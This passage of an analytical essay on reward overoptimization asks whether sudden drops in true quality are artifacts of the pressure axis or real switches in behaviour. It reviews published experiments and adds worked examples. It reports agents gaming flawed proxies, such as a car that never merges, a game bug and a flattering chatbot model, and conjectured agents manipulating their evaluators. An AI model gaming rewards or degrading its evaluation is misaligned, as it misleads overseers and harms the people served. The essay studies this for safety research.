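The formula they used is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues showed, and plotting against the true divergence can change the curve's shape again. In the three-answer example from the first section, the hack has a 2% chance under the starting policy, so the true divergence can never exceed log 50, or about 3.9 nats. Best-of-200 already reaches 3.8, so a plot against the true divergence ends just beyond that point, while a plot against the formula continues along a flat floor indefinitely. Among the values of n in that section's table, gold reward drops most per nat between n = 10 and n = 50 on the true scale, but between n = 50 and n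 = 100 on the formula's scale.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single answer. For long answers δ is usually small, so the two plots should look alike.

Published data can also look different on different axes. Aouad and colleagues trained ten proxies, each on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each. They plotted the results on two axes. When the axis is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, the ten points lie close to a straight line. On a linear axis, the fitted line becomes a curve that makes two thirds of its rise in the first tenth of the plot and then seems to flatten out.

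The newer experiment's range includes the point where Gao and colleagues had reported a critical threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies predicted preferences little better than chance. The newer experiment used different models and a different measure of success, so it does not rule out such a threshold, but one smooth curve fits its results from 600 comparisons upward.

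### Steps and draws as sources of suddenness

Researchers usually plot reinforcement learning results against training steps. Each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so changes to the policy accumulate. This explains why Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly quadratically in runs without a KL penalty. Since d is the square root of the divergence, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and a plot against steps has about the same shape as a plot against d.

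With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, gold reward in their reinforcement learning equation peaks at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at 55 nats. If training reaches the peak at step 1,000, it reaches zero at about step 2,700. On axes that end where the reward returns to zero, the decline takes up 86% of a KL axis, 63% of an axis of training steps, and only 13% of a logarithmic axis of steps. The same loss looks gradual on the KL axis but looks like a sudden drop at the right-hand edge of the logarithmic one. The first two percentages do not depend on a and b, because in this equation the reward always returns to zero at e (about 2.72) times the value of d at the peak.

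The square relationship can make a steady decline look like a threshold. Suppose quality falls by the same amount for every nat of divergence from the start of training. Plotted against KL, quality is a straight line. Plotted against steps, it curves downward, with 1% of the total loss occurring in the first tenth of the run, 25% by the halfway point, and 19% in the last tenth alone. Someone watching the training curve would see little change for a long time and then a steep drop, and might look for a cause in the middle of the run.

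The same effect makes the spacing of measurements uneven. If a run ends at 50 nats and the researchers save ten checkpoints at equal intervals of steps, the first interval covers half a nat and the last covers 9.5. A large drop in quality between the final two checkpoints may only reflect the greater distance between them.

Rare exploits can produce a similar effect under best-of-n. If one output in 10,000 is a hack that always gets the highest proxy reward, best-of-n returns a hack with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. Plotted against n, this probability rises fastest at the first draw and more slowly after that, so the curve shows no onset. Plotted against log n, it stays near zero until about n = 1,000, where it reaches 10%, and then climbs to 90% by about n = 23,000. For any rare exploit, the climb from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in n, and a rarer exploit only shifts the climb to the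 right. The conventional KL axis for best-of-n is nearly logarithmic in n, so plots that use it will usually show a late onset for rare exploits that outrank everything else.

This is the most persuasive version of the case against the pressure measure, since nothing about the policy or the proxy changes at n = 1,000. But by the same argument, a gradual curve against n doesn't show that the process is gradual, any more than a takeoff against log n shows that it is sudden.

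### What a change of axis cannot alter

All these conversions are strictly increasing, so more pressure on one axis always means more on the other, and continuous, so neighboring points stay neighbors. They can move the points of a plot left or right, but they cannot change the points' heights or left-to-right order.

Changing the pressure measure therefore doesn't change whether the curve has a peak, how high the peak is, or the order of the policies. The worked curve reaches its peak gain of 1 at best-of-147 on every axis. If quality fell while proxy reward rose between two successive policies, that is also true on every axis, so overoptimization itself cannot be an artifact of the pressure measure.

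A true jump also remains under any pressure measure, because changing the measure only moves points sideways and cannot fill a vertical gap. If a jump persists however finely researchers vary the pressure, the choice of measure did not create it.

Rescaling the pressure axis can change a curve's slope and curvature, where its decline is steepest, and how much of the plot the decline takes up. How sudden the decline looks depends on all of these. For example, pressure could be measured by the total amount that gold reward has moved so far, up or down. On that axis, every continuous curve that only rises to one peak and then falls has two straight, equally steep sides. Nobody would use this axis in practice, because placing a policy on it requires already knowing how gold reward has changed. But the example shows that the shape of a decline establishes little by itself.

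A kink, where the slope changes at a single point, is an intermediate case. It remains after conversion between KL and n because that conversion is smooth, but the choice of axis can also create a kink. If engineers halve the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, partway through a run, quality plotted against steps will probably bend at that point, even if the relation between quality and KL divergence has not changed.

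### Curves with different numbers of turns

Conversion also cannot change how many times a curve switches between rising and falling. For best-of-n, that number depends on how true quality varies across the proxy's ranking of outputs. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) worked out the possible curve shapes in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

They rank the starting policy's outputs from lowest to highest proxy score and ask how true quality changes along the ranking. Best-of-n averages quality over the ranking, with more weight on the top as n grows. The table gives the four resulting shapes, with the team's names for them.

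| Shape of the best-of-n curve | Quality near the bottom of the ranking | Quality near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises with proxy score | rises |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls |
| Reward grokking (a fall, then a rise) | falls | rises |
| Immediate decline | falls | falls |

Their own example of reward hacking can be solved exactly. The proxy score x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across outputs, and true quality is proportional to x¹²(1−x). Quality rises with the proxy score until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. If quality is scaled so that the best possible output scores 1, average quality is 0.19 for a single draw, peaks at 0.68 for both best-of-12 and best-of-13, and falls to 0.43 for best-of-50 and 0.03 for best-of-1,000.

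Khalaf and colleagues call the position of the peak the "hacking threshold", the parameter value beyond which true reward declines while proxy reward and divergence keep increasing. In the example, that value is 12 or 13 draws, or about 1.6 nats. Their threshold therefore does not imply a sudden change, and it identifies the same policy on any axis. They prove that the divergence changes smoothly with the sampling method's parameter, so their results about n also apply to plots against KL.

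They also state a theorem that a best-of-n curve can have at most one turning point if true quality is bounded and never negative, but this is too strong. Suppose an output has a true quality of 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Average quality is then 0.40 for a single draw, 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.05 for best-of-50 and 0.63 for best-of-1,000, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

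Integration by parts does prove a weaker statement, that the best-of-n curve cannot change direction more often than true quality does along the proxy's ranking. If quality rises and then falls along the ranking, the curve has at most one peak, as the team says. If quality changes direction more often, a decline may not be permanent, and the first peak a researcher finds may not be the highest point. In the counterexample, the average approaches 1 as n grows, so a search that settled on best-of-3 would miss most of the available quality.

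The team also tested real proxies. They took 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and used a reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences as the gold standard. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without random errors in a quarter of the labels. With some proxies, gold reward showed the familiar rise and fall, which was more pronounced when the labels contained errors or the data were scarce. With others, gold reward fell from the start, so the unoptimized policy was best.

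In a few cases, gold reward fell or stayed flat at small and medium values of n, then rose at larger ones in what the team calls a "sudden uptick". They left the cause for future work. One possibility is that the proxy ranks a small group of excellent outputs at the very top, above a larger group of flawed ones. Outputs in the top 0.1% hardly affect best-of-50, but 63% of pools of 1,000 contain at least one. On a logarithmic axis, these outputs would make quality rise late and suddenly, just as a rare exploit would make it fall. If so, the change in direction is real, since rescaling the axis cannot remove it, but its suddenness comes at least partly from how n is plotted.

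### Different methods, different policies

The conversions so far relabel one family of policies. Best-of-1,000 is the same policy whether we measure its pressure as 1,000 draws or 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning produces different policies, so the argument from the pressure measure does not extend to it.

Best-of-n only selects among outputs of the starting policy, so it stays close to that policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* describes the slow, logarithmic growth of its KL divergence with n as the method's main limitation, which makes it suitable only for small amounts of optimization. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy, but Gao and colleagues found that it needs far more KL divergence to achieve the same amount of optimization. At a given divergence, it has typically produced less improvement and less overoptimization than best-of-n.

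On a KL axis, reinforcement learning looks like the safer method because its gold reward peaks later. The team rejected this reading and concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can diverge far from its starting point without any effect on reward. For example, suppose a policy opens its answers with one of eight equally likely greetings, chosen independently of everything else. If training makes it always use the same greeting, its KL divergence from the initial policy rises by log 8, or about 2.1 nats, but its answers are no better or worse. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter the policy's behavior substantially while adding very little divergence.

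Reinforcement learning differs from best-of-n in more than how much divergence it wastes. The team also plotted gold reward directly against proxy reward, which requires no separate measure of pressure. The two methods looked much more alike on this plot, but reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward. Relabeling n, steps or nats moves points sideways but cannot change the height of a peak, so it cannot make the two methods' curves coincide.

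Their experiments with a KL penalty show that the choice of axis can also change how two versions of the same method compare. The penalty reduces the reward in proportion to how far the policy has drifted. When the team plotted gold reward against KL divergence, runs with and without the penalty followed the same curve, and the penalty acted like stopping training early. But for a given divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy reward and no measurable improvement in gold reward. The penalty therefore looks harmless on a KL axis but harmful on a proxy-reward axis, because the policy needs a higher proxy score to reach the same gold reward. The team cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

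Some methods do take nearly the same path. Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. For both methods, the highest gold reward grew in the same way with the number of comparisons. Khalaf and colleagues studied a variant of best-of-n that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. Assuming evenly spread proxy scores, they found that its divergence differed from that of exponential tilting by at most 0.007 nats when both had the same average proxy reward. These methods only reweight the starting policy's outputs by proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and its updates can also shift things that the proxy does not score.

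*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses a counterexample to show that the maximum distance a method can travel does not determine how vulnerable it is to proxy failure. One method may travel far in directions where the proxy is accurate, while another makes a short move onto an exploit close to the starting policy. The paper extends this to systems that optimize their own written instructions, where the length of an edit is a poor measure of pressure. A single added line can change behavior a great deal, and a long addition can change it very little. Two edits of the same length may also have very different effects, so edit length does not even put the policies in a consistent order.

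Within a single training run, KL divergence can also stop rising with the number of steps, as it did in Gao's runs when the KL penalty was strong enough. Many steps then corresponded to nearly the same KL, so if quality had fallen during that period, a plot against KL would have shown a vertical drop that a plot against steps would not. The gold reward leveled off as well, so no false jump appeared.

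*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the KL divergence rose too far and then came back down as training converged, so the plot of reward against divergence was shaped like a hook. Two policies from different steps of the same run can therefore have the same divergence but may differ in quality. The paper warns that engineers who stop training when the divergence reaches a target may stop during the overshoot, before the policy has settled.

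## The case that some thresholds are real changes in behaviour

An agent may behave one way at one level of capability and another way just above it. Its true quality then drops because its behavior changed, and measuring quality or optimization pressure differently would not remove the drop. The four cases Pan and colleagues reported in 2022 are the main early evidence that such switches happen.

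### Four simulations and nine flawed rewards

The team trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments. In the first, the agent controls a few autonomous cars among human-like drivers on a highway. In the second, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak in a population modeled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it flies the plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

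The team wrote nine proxies for these environments, with three kinds of flaw. Some include the right goals but weight them wrongly, for example by giving too little weight to smooth driving. Others use the wrong quantity to measure the right concept, such as average speed instead of average commute time to measure congestion. Others cover too small an area, such as highways but not the local streets onto which traffic spills.

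For each of nine proxies, Pan and colleagues trained policies whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and scored them on the true reward. The simulator calculates that reward from a formula, so there is no gold model for the policy to exploit. True reward fell with size for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five it fell suddenly, which the team called a phase transition, meaning a critical size at which proxy reward rises rapidly, true reward drops rapidly and the policy's behaviour changes qualitatively.

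Some flawed proxies did no harm. In one Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the two rewards rose together. However, a few agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues.

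### The car that never merges

The clearest transition comes from a highway with an on-ramp, where the true reward favors short commutes and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller policies merge their car into the traffic, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger policies leave the car stopped on the ramp. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, which raises the average speed, but the average commute gets longer because the passengers on the ramp never arrive.

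An example with invented numbers shows how average speed and average commute time can both rise. Suppose 40 cars drive one kilometer along the highway while one car waits to join. If it merges, the highway traffic slows from 30 to 27 meters per second and the merging car averages 25. The average speed is 27 meters per second and the average commute is 37 seconds. If the car instead sits on the ramp for all ten minutes of the simulation, the average speed rises to 29 meters per second and the average commute to 47 seconds. One stopped car lowers the average speed only slightly, however long it waits, but every second of waiting adds to the average commute.

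Commute time is a continuous metric with no pass mark, so the argument about exact match and pass rates cannot explain this drop.

A continuous metric can still be steep. Commute time is distance divided by speed, so it climbs faster and faster as a car approaches a standstill. If larger policies simply drove more slowly, at 20, 15, 10, 5 and 1 meters per second, they would take 50, 67, 100, 200 and 1,000 seconds to cover one kilometer. Speed would fall almost evenly, but commute time would appear to hit a threshold at the last step. Pan and colleagues' description of the policies is evidence against this explanation, because merging and refusing to merge are different maneuvers. But they describe only one policy from each side of the transition, so we can't tell from their description how the policies in between drove.

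The stopped car is a better candidate for a real switch than the changes in the other environments, which look more like matters of degree. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy covers public health and the economy but leaves out political cost. The larger policy imposes restrictions before hospitals show signs of trouble, which keeps both infections and average restrictions low but would be unpopular. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is the cost of treatment. Larger policies give more insulin, and at $0.32 a unit the extra insulin costs more than the $1,350 emergency visits it prevents. A policy can restrict a little earlier or give a little more insulin, so neither change requires a jump.

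### What stands behind the transition lines

Pan and colleagues marked each transition with a dashed red line on a plot of reward against model size. They do not report a rule for placing the line, a statistical test of a break against a smooth curve, or the number of training runs per size. The best guide to how many policies they trained is the 10 to 23 policies per task in a benchmark they built from the traffic and pandemic policies to test whether software can flag misbehaving agents. They estimated each policy's true reward from 5 to 32 simulated episodes.

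If the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, those counts imply that neighboring policies differ in size by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.8. A gradual change that happens within one such step would look like a jump. The benchmark cannot settle whether a change was gradual. One author labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to its true reward, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones, which probably would have included any policies halfway through a gradual transition.

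The number of training runs matters even more, because each size is a separately trained system and chance affects what it learns. Suppose the probability that a trained policy stops rises steadily over five sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If researchers train one policy per size, and each either merges or stops, there is a 57% chance that the plot shows merging up to some size and stopping at every larger one, which looks like a phase transition. Training twenty policies per size would make the gradual rise clear.

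*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators and also found that the proxies fail. In the traffic simulator, higher average speed went with shorter commutes under a policy that imitates human drivers, so average speed looked like a sensible proxy. But optimizing it lowered true reward below that of the human-like policy. This supports Pan and colleagues' finding that the proxies fail, but it doesn't show that they fail suddenly.

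It also explains why the failure is hard to foresee. In most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, proxy and true reward were positively correlated across episodes, even for policies that were hacking the proxy. The correlation was measured on the behavior that produced the data, and an optimized policy may behave in ways that hardly appear in those data.

### Other routes to a more capable agent

Model size is a rough stand-in for capability, so Pan and colleagues also tried three other changes, each in one environment.

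| What they increased | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Riverraid | rose | rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of the agent's actions | Traffic | roughly constant | fell |
| Share of the population tested for infection | Pandemic | no clear change | fell slightly |

They varied precision by rounding each acceleration the policy chose to the nearest multiple of some number, then making that number smaller. In the pandemic simulation, more testing gives the agent a more accurate picture of the outbreak.

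True reward fell in all three cases, which suggests that the decline is not peculiar to network size. The checks provide much less evidence about suddenness, since the phase transitions the team reports are all transitions in model size. In two of the checks, proxy reward stayed about the same while true reward fell, which differs from the usual pattern of proxy failure. In those cases the more capable agent found a different policy that earns about the same proxy reward but that people would like less.

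Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on whether capability makes hacking worse. Gao and colleagues optimized two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxies. They expected the larger one to overoptimize sooner, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. The larger policy started out better and gained less. The team acknowledged that two sizes differing by a factor of five are weak evidence for a trend, and Pan and colleagues covered a far wider range.

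*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, found the opposite trend to Pan and colleagues. It measures hacking as the gap between an agent's score on tests it can see and its score on hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests, so the gap shrank as general ability rose, though even the strongest models had some gap. This shows that greater capability need not bring more hacking, but it does not contradict a transition within one family of policies, because the models come from different developers and differ in much besides size.

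### How two behaviors can trade places

A simple model can produce both results. Suppose an agent can behave in one of two ways. Behavior A is doing the task, and behavior B is an exploit that earns little in clumsy hands and a lot in skilled ones. Let c stand for capability, and let the proxy rewards be

A: 1 + 0.1c

B: −1 + 0.5c

A and B both earn 1.5 at c = 5. A perfect maximizer chooses A below that point and B above it. If A's value to people equals its proxy score and B is worth nothing, true quality climbs to 1.5 and then drops to zero at c = 5. The jump is real, even though both payoffs change at a constant rate.

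In this model, the two behaviors give the same proxy reward at the crossing, so proxy reward doesn't jump there and only its slope changes, from 0.1 to 0.5. Researchers can use this to tell different kinds of switch apart, because a jump would mean that weaker agents had missed an exploit that already gave a higher proxy reward than what they were doing. The threshold would then depend on the agent's ability to find the exploit rather than on how much reward the exploit gives.

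The stopped car may be a case of late discovery. Keeping a car still is hardly more difficult than merging it, so it is not obvious why a small network could not do it. A larger network may learn more accurately which behavior earns more reward. Pan and colleagues enlarged the network that chooses actions and the network that estimates future reward together, so their experiments cannot separate the two effects.

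Real training is not perfect maximization. A noisier optimizer might choose B with probability

sigmoid(0.4(c − 5) / T)

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and T is the amount of noise. The quantity 0.4(c − 5) is B's advantage in proxy reward. When it is zero, the optimizer picks either behavior half the time, and when it is large compared with T, the optimizer nearly always picks the better-paid one.

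| Capability c | Share of B, T = 0.1 | True quality, T = 0.1 | Share of B, T = 1 | True quality, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0% | 1.20 | 23% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2% | 1.37 | 40% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.75 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.03 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.00 | 77% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.00 | 88% | 0.24 |

With T = 0.1, the share of B goes from 10% to 90% while c increases by about 1.1, and true quality drops sharply. With T = 1, the same change takes an increase of about 11, and true quality rises slightly and then falls gradually. The behaviors, their payoffs and the crossing point are identical in both cases, so the suddenness depends on the optimizer's noise. It also depends on how quickly the payoffs separate. If B's advantage grew half as fast, the change would take twice the increase in c at either noise level.

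With any noise, the jump becomes a steep stretch, and the arguments about rescaled axes apply to it again. The T = 0.1 curve, for example, bends smoothly when plotted on a fine enough scale. But every output is still one of two distinct behaviors, A or B, and only their proportions change.

Under the same model, more capable agents would hack less, as in *SpecBench*, if skill raised the payoff of honest work faster than that of the exploit. The payoffs can also change for reasons other than capability. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that language models in training switched back to hacking sooner when the experimenters limited how much reward correct solutions could contribute.

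Averaging across situations can hide real switches in behaviour. The capability c at which an exploit starts to yield more reward than honest work may differ between situations. If these switching points are spread evenly between c = 2 and c = 8, a perfect maximizer switches abruptly in every situation, but its average hacking rate rises in a straight line from zero to 100% over that range. A smooth average curve is therefore weak evidence that no switch occurred.

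### Corners and faces

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric account of why true reward can start to fall at a definite point. They study environments with finitely many states and actions. For any policy, one can list how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these numbers, weighted by the reward function.

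The lists for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The corners are policies that always take the same action in a given state. Since reward is a weighted sum, some corner always achieves the maximum. Training that follows the steepest increase in reward moves in a straight line through the interior until it hits a face, then along the face until it hits an edge, and so on until it reaches the best corner.

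A two-dimensional example shows the effect on true quality. Suppose a chatbot's policy consists of two probabilities, x for checking its facts and y for flattering the user, so the possible policies form a square. The proxy reward is 2x + y, since raters like both, and true quality is x − 0.5y. Training starts at x = y = 0.5.

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
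| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Path reaches the edge | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.625 |
| Final corner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

At first, training raises both probabilities, x twice as fast as y, and the gain from fact-checking outweighs the harm from flattery. Once x reaches 100%, only more flattery can increase the proxy, so any further gain in proxy reward lowers true quality.

In this account, failure begins at a kink, an exact point where true quality changes direction without dropping suddenly. That point is a property of the system, because it is where the policy can no longer raise its score without lowering true quality. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the optimization path. They argue that later turns in the path are therefore more likely to be harmful, which would explain why failure tends to appear as optimization increases.

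A real jump appears if the proxy changes instead of the optimization pressure. Suppose the raters' weight on flattery moves from slightly below zero to slightly above it. Full optimization then ends at x = 1, y = 1 instead of x = 1, y = 0, so true quality drops abruptly from 1 to 0.5. In an environment with two states and two actions, Karwowski and colleagues describe the trained policy as jumping to a different endpoint once the angle between the proxy and the true reward passes a critical value. Capability could have the same effect if it changes what each behavior earns under the proxy, as it does in the model with A and B. This is an inference, since Karwowski and colleagues' experiments do not vary capability.

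Those experiments cover thousands of small environments, including grids to cross, grids with a cliff, trees and randomly generated worlds. For each one, the team drew a true reward, made proxies by mixing it with a second random reward in ten different proportions, and trained at increasing levels of pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, out of 30,400 data points. This counts drops of any size, and most were small. In one follow-up set of random environments, the average drop was a little under 3% of the distance between the worst and the best policy. Proxies further from the true reward produced larger drops, and with closer proxies the true reward peaked at higher pressure. The number of states made no significant difference.

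These figures show how common a decline is, but not how sharp. The team's main measure is the size of the drop from peak to end, whatever its shape. Their two training methods also add randomness to the policy, which shrinks as pressure grows. For a choice between two actions, one of these methods is exactly the sigmoid rule above. At any finite pressure, such a policy doesn't reach the corners, and its path rounds off the kinks.

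The geometry also makes the turning point partly predictable. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that needs only the proxy and an upper limit on the angle between it and the true reward. The rule stops training once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below the length of the proxy's reward vector times the sine of that angle. In the chatbot example, the angle is 53 degrees and the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the first leg and 1.00 on the second, so the rule stops training exactly at the edge. In experiments, the rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Using it also requires knowing roughly how wrong the proxy is, and nobody can calculate the polytope of a large language model.

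### Policies that act on their evaluator

In all these cases the evaluator stays fixed while the policy adapts to it. A capable enough policy might also interfere with how people or reward models judge it, and several researchers expect that a threshold could occur where this interference begins.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the aspects it leaves out at every level of capability, so the proven part of their theory contains no threshold.

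Wang and Huang then conjecture that above a critical budget, B*, the agent starts spending effort on degrading the evaluation itself, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. Below B*, honest effort is too valuable to divert, but its returns diminish as the budget grows, so manipulation eventually yields more at the margin. They also conjecture that if this transition is "sufficiently sharp", making the agent more capable may make people worse off over some range. They say that they have not proved either conjecture and that testing them requires more capable systems.

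The sharpness in the second conjecture is an assumption that does not follow from the reasoning behind B*. Suppose honest effort e earns the agent 2√e and each unit of manipulation earns 0.1. The next unit of honest effort is worth 1/√e, which falls to 0.1 at e = 100. An agent with a budget of 99 does no manipulation, an agent with 101 spends one unit on it, and an agent with 150 spends 50. The threshold at 100 is real, but it is a kink because manipulation grows gradually from zero above it. A jump would need another feature, such as manipulation that achieves nothing until the agent puts a lot of effort into it.

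The model also leaves out the kind of failure that Pan and colleagues observed. It assumes that effort can neglect an aspect of quality but never damage one, so a more capable agent always does people more good as long as the evaluation stays intact. The car on the ramp, however, makes commuters worse off without changing how speed is measured.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy allow for that kind of harm in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They consider agents rewarded for outcomes, regardless of the actions that lead to them, and give conditions under which optimizing almost any fixed reward of this type ends in catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent one pursuing an arbitrary goal is competent enough to do great damage. They also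 prove that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results, so value first rises with capability and later falls. They define catastrophe by a cut-off in value, set between what an uninformed agent achieves and what a capable agent achieves with an arbitrary goal, so a gradual decline can cross it just as a sudden one can.

Gao and colleagues reported the smoothest results in this literature, with fitted equations that predicted gold reward well beyond the data they were based on. But they wrote that their policies were not powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They thought it plausible that future systems would be, that such manipulation might come with phase changes, and that their scaling laws might then break down, so they advised caution in extrapolating from them. Their experiments do not test this possibility, but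 a smooth trend measured on policies that cannot manipulate their evaluator gives no information about the point at which policies become able to.

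## Whether any measure of pressure deserves preference

A threshold would deserve more weight if its axis measured something that limits how much a policy can gain or lose. KL divergence comes closest, because Pinsker's inequality links it to quality however the policy was produced. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses the inequality to bound the growth of proxy error. If the error on any output lies in a range of width w, optimization can change the average error by at most w·√(KL/2). The inequality holds for any bounded score and any two policies, so it also limits how much gold reward or a hacking rate can change between checkpoints. If two neighboring checkpoints are 0.02 nats apart, their hacking rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. Going from 10% to 90% takes at least about 1.8 nats.

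A jump in a bounded quality score always comes with a jump in the policy's output distribution. No similar relation holds for steps, compute or parameters, since a single large update can change a policy completely. Researchers who see a jump in quality can measure the divergence between the checkpoints on either side to learn whether they skipped the stages in between. They have to compare the two checkpoints directly, because two policies can be equally far from the starting policy and very far from each other, so the usual plot, with divergence from the start on the horizontal axis, can still show a vertical drop.

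### How far the data can carry a policy

Aouad and colleagues obtain a limit that also includes the data behind the proxy. In their model, a large pool of possible responses has gold rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. An annotator compares M pairs of responses, and the policy then picks a relevant response, using the comparisons and staying within K nats of a starting policy that has no information about rewards. Its average gain is at most

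σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The K in this formula comes from the standard inequality that, for any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. If f is t times a response's reward above the average, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K). The M comes from counting the responses that the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so it can do no better than pick the best of 2pM normal draws, which is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average.

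The ceiling therefore rises with divergence up to log(1 + 2pM) nats and is flat after that. Each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons raises the point where it flattens by about 2.3 nats. In best-of-n, where the divergence is roughly log n − 1, the same increase means the ceiling flattens at about ten times as many draws.

The theory does not predict a fall in gold reward beyond the bend. The proof that a policy can get close to the ceiling uses an idealized proxy, which scores each response at its average gold reward given all the information in the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy harder never lowers expected gold reward, which rises and then levels off. A decline requires a worse proxy that overrates some responses. The bend marks the divergence beyond which more pressure cannot help, but the actual peak may come earlier.

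In their experiments with the smallest proxy model, which has 600 million parameters, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and the two could be distinguished only with the larger two proxy models. √(log M) still explained about 95% of the variation when simulated annotator noise reversed a third of the preference labels.

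The position of the peak is less certain. The team did not fit it, and p is a stylized quantity that the experiments do not measure. For the largest dataset, lowering p from 1 to 0.01 would move the predicted bend from 13.3 nats to 8.7. The largest n they tried, 8,192, corresponds to 8.0 nats on the conventional formula, which is below both predictions. The results support the claim about how much quality a given amount of data can yield, but they do not establish the divergence at which quality stops improving.

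If the proxy has learned from later versions of a policy, the policy's divergence from its first version is a poor guide to how close it is to failing. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement learning equation that retraining the proxy on fresh feedback at k equally spaced points would put the peak k times as far out, with distance measured as the square root of KL. They assumed that the constants stay the same and that these distances add up. With the invented constants used earlier, which put the peak at 7.4 nats, two rounds would put it at about 30 nats. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and they expected the equation to break down when the rounds are very short.

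### Whether different runs line up on KL

If KL measured pressure well, quality should peak at about the same divergence in runs that differ in other respects. It did for the two policies that Gao and colleagues compared, which had 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy moved fewer nats in the same number of training steps, so it must have peaked at a later step. A plot against steps would show two turning points where the plot against KL shows one. The results looked similar with a much larger proxy.

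Later experiments gave a less tidy result. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that skip the reward model and directly train the policy to make answers people preferred more likely relative to those they rejected. They trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using three of these methods and seven strengths of the penalty on drift. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

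Win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Many runs with loose limits on drift did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning equation from Gao and colleagues fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in √KL did about as well. Win rate also rose and then fell when the team approximated KL in the opposite direction, averaging over the starting policy's outputs instead of the new policy's.

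The peaks fell at different KL divergences for different model sizes. Under the same penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger ones and began to decline almost immediately. With one of the three methods, the largest model hardly declined at all. These results probably differ from Gao and colleagues' because these methods have no separate proxy. The policy's own probabilities serve as the proxy, so a smaller policy is also a smaller proxy, and smaller proxies failed sooner in Gao and colleagues' experiments too. Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of a summary. The peaks of different policies may therefore fall at similar KL divergences only when the policies are optimized against the same proxy.

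### High proxy reward at almost no divergence

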